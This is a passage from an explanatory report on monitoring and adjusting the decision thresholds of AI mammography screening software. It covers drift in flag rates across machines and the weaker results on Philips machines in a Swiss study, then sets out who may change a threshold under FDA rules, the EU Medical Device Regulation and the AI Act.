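| Flag rate jumps on every machine on one day | New version of the AI program | Restore the old version or reset the threshold |
| Flag rate and readers' call-back rate rise together | Different women attending | Keep the threshold and check precision |
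| Flag rate is steady but precision falls | Less cancer, or worse ranking | Test the ranking on recent labelled cases |
| More missed cancers among unflagged women | Threshold too high, or worse ranking | Review the images and test the ranking |

The clinic should agree beforehand on how large a change in the flag rate will trigger an investigation. For example, it might investigate when a machine's flag rate falls outside its expected range for one week, or stays more than 2 percentage points from its usual level for a month. A rise in the flag rate does not always call for a higher threshold, since more of the women screened may have cancer.

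In screening, the annual review of interval cancers is the only direct check on missed disease. This check takes time, and the main result of the Swedish MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up. Reviewers should look up the scores that the program gave to the women with interval cancers. If many scores were just below the threshold, a lower threshold might have caught those cancers, and the clinic can calculate how many more false alarms it would have caused. If the scores were as low as those of healthy women, no reasonable threshold would have helped.

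### When a new threshold is not enough

A new threshold cannot restore a model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, but in the NHS study the AUROC, which measures that ability, held steady. Kelly and colleagues expect resetting the threshold to work for moderate drift, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the model. A retrained model needs a new threshold on every machine.

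On the Philips machines in the Swiss study, the AI found only 27 of the 35 cancers even after the researchers lowered the threshold, while the radiologists found 33. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using AI on such a machine. They suspect that the maker trained the AI on too few Philips images, because an executive told them most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The AI's licence nevertheless covered all three machines in the study, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed between machines.

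The evidence that the program ranks Philips images worse is not conclusive. With 35 cancers, the intervals for Philips and Siemens overlap widely. The comparison with radiologists is also biased in their favour, because the study followed women for only a year. The new Philips threshold was fairly strict, flagging 8.4% of women against 12.9% on Siemens, which explains some of the lower sensitivity. But lowering it further would soon flag many more healthy women. About two thirds of all Philips images scored 4 or less, and a quarter of the cancers found there at screening scored 16 or less, so the remaining cancers have scores close to those of most healthy women. Until there are more cases, the cautious choice is to leave Philips images to two human readers.

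### Who may change the threshold

Changing a threshold takes seconds, but it can double the number of women called back or leave cancers undetected. Regulators therefore treat the threshold as part of the medical device, and who may change it depends partly on what the manufacturer planned in advance.

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an authorised device may have to apply to the FDA again. It can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. According to the FDA's current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Changes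 outside the plan still need FDA review (Jha, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*).

A plan for local thresholds might allow the manufacturer to move the threshold within a fixed range for each site. It would state how many local examinations the manufacturer must use, which limits on call-backs and sensitivity the new threshold must meet, and what happens if it doesn't. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling, which matters because a hospital has to know that its threshold has moved.

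The guidance is for manufacturers, so a hospital cannot write such a plan for someone else's product. Some programs come with a choice of settings, and a hospital that picks one of them is generally using the device as authorised. A hospital that needs a threshold outside those settings should take its local data to the manufacturer.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance responsible for it as a manufacturer. A hospital that overrides a fixed threshold on its own could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties. According to the certification company DQS, as of March 2026 AI devices could be certified only under this regulation or its counterpart for laboratory tests, with no separate assessment under the EU's AI Act.

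The AI Act will add further duties. AI software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, as the International Bar Association explains. The rules for such products were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. (The earlier date of 2 December 2027 is for other high-risk uses, such as those in employment.)

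Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, meaning the party responsible for it. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A manufacturer that includes a range of local thresholds in that assessment should therefore be able to adjust them later without a new assessment, much as with an FDA plan. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to give a new one technical documents, information on known failure modes and access for testing. It also includes the AI Act's requirements in the existing assessment for medical devices, so a manufacturer should not need two procedures.

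The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent requirements in the device rules may replace those of the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that assess medical devices, warns that these bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act and that one extra year may not be enough. The Commission also proposed changes to the device regulations in December 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

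A hospital's contract with the manufacturer should name the thresholds that the hospital may choose itself, require the manufacturer to announce new versions, and set a deadline for the manufacturer to respond when the hospital reports a shift. It should also let the hospital switch the program off on one machine and keep it on the others, since that may be the only safe response when that machine's flag rate jumps.
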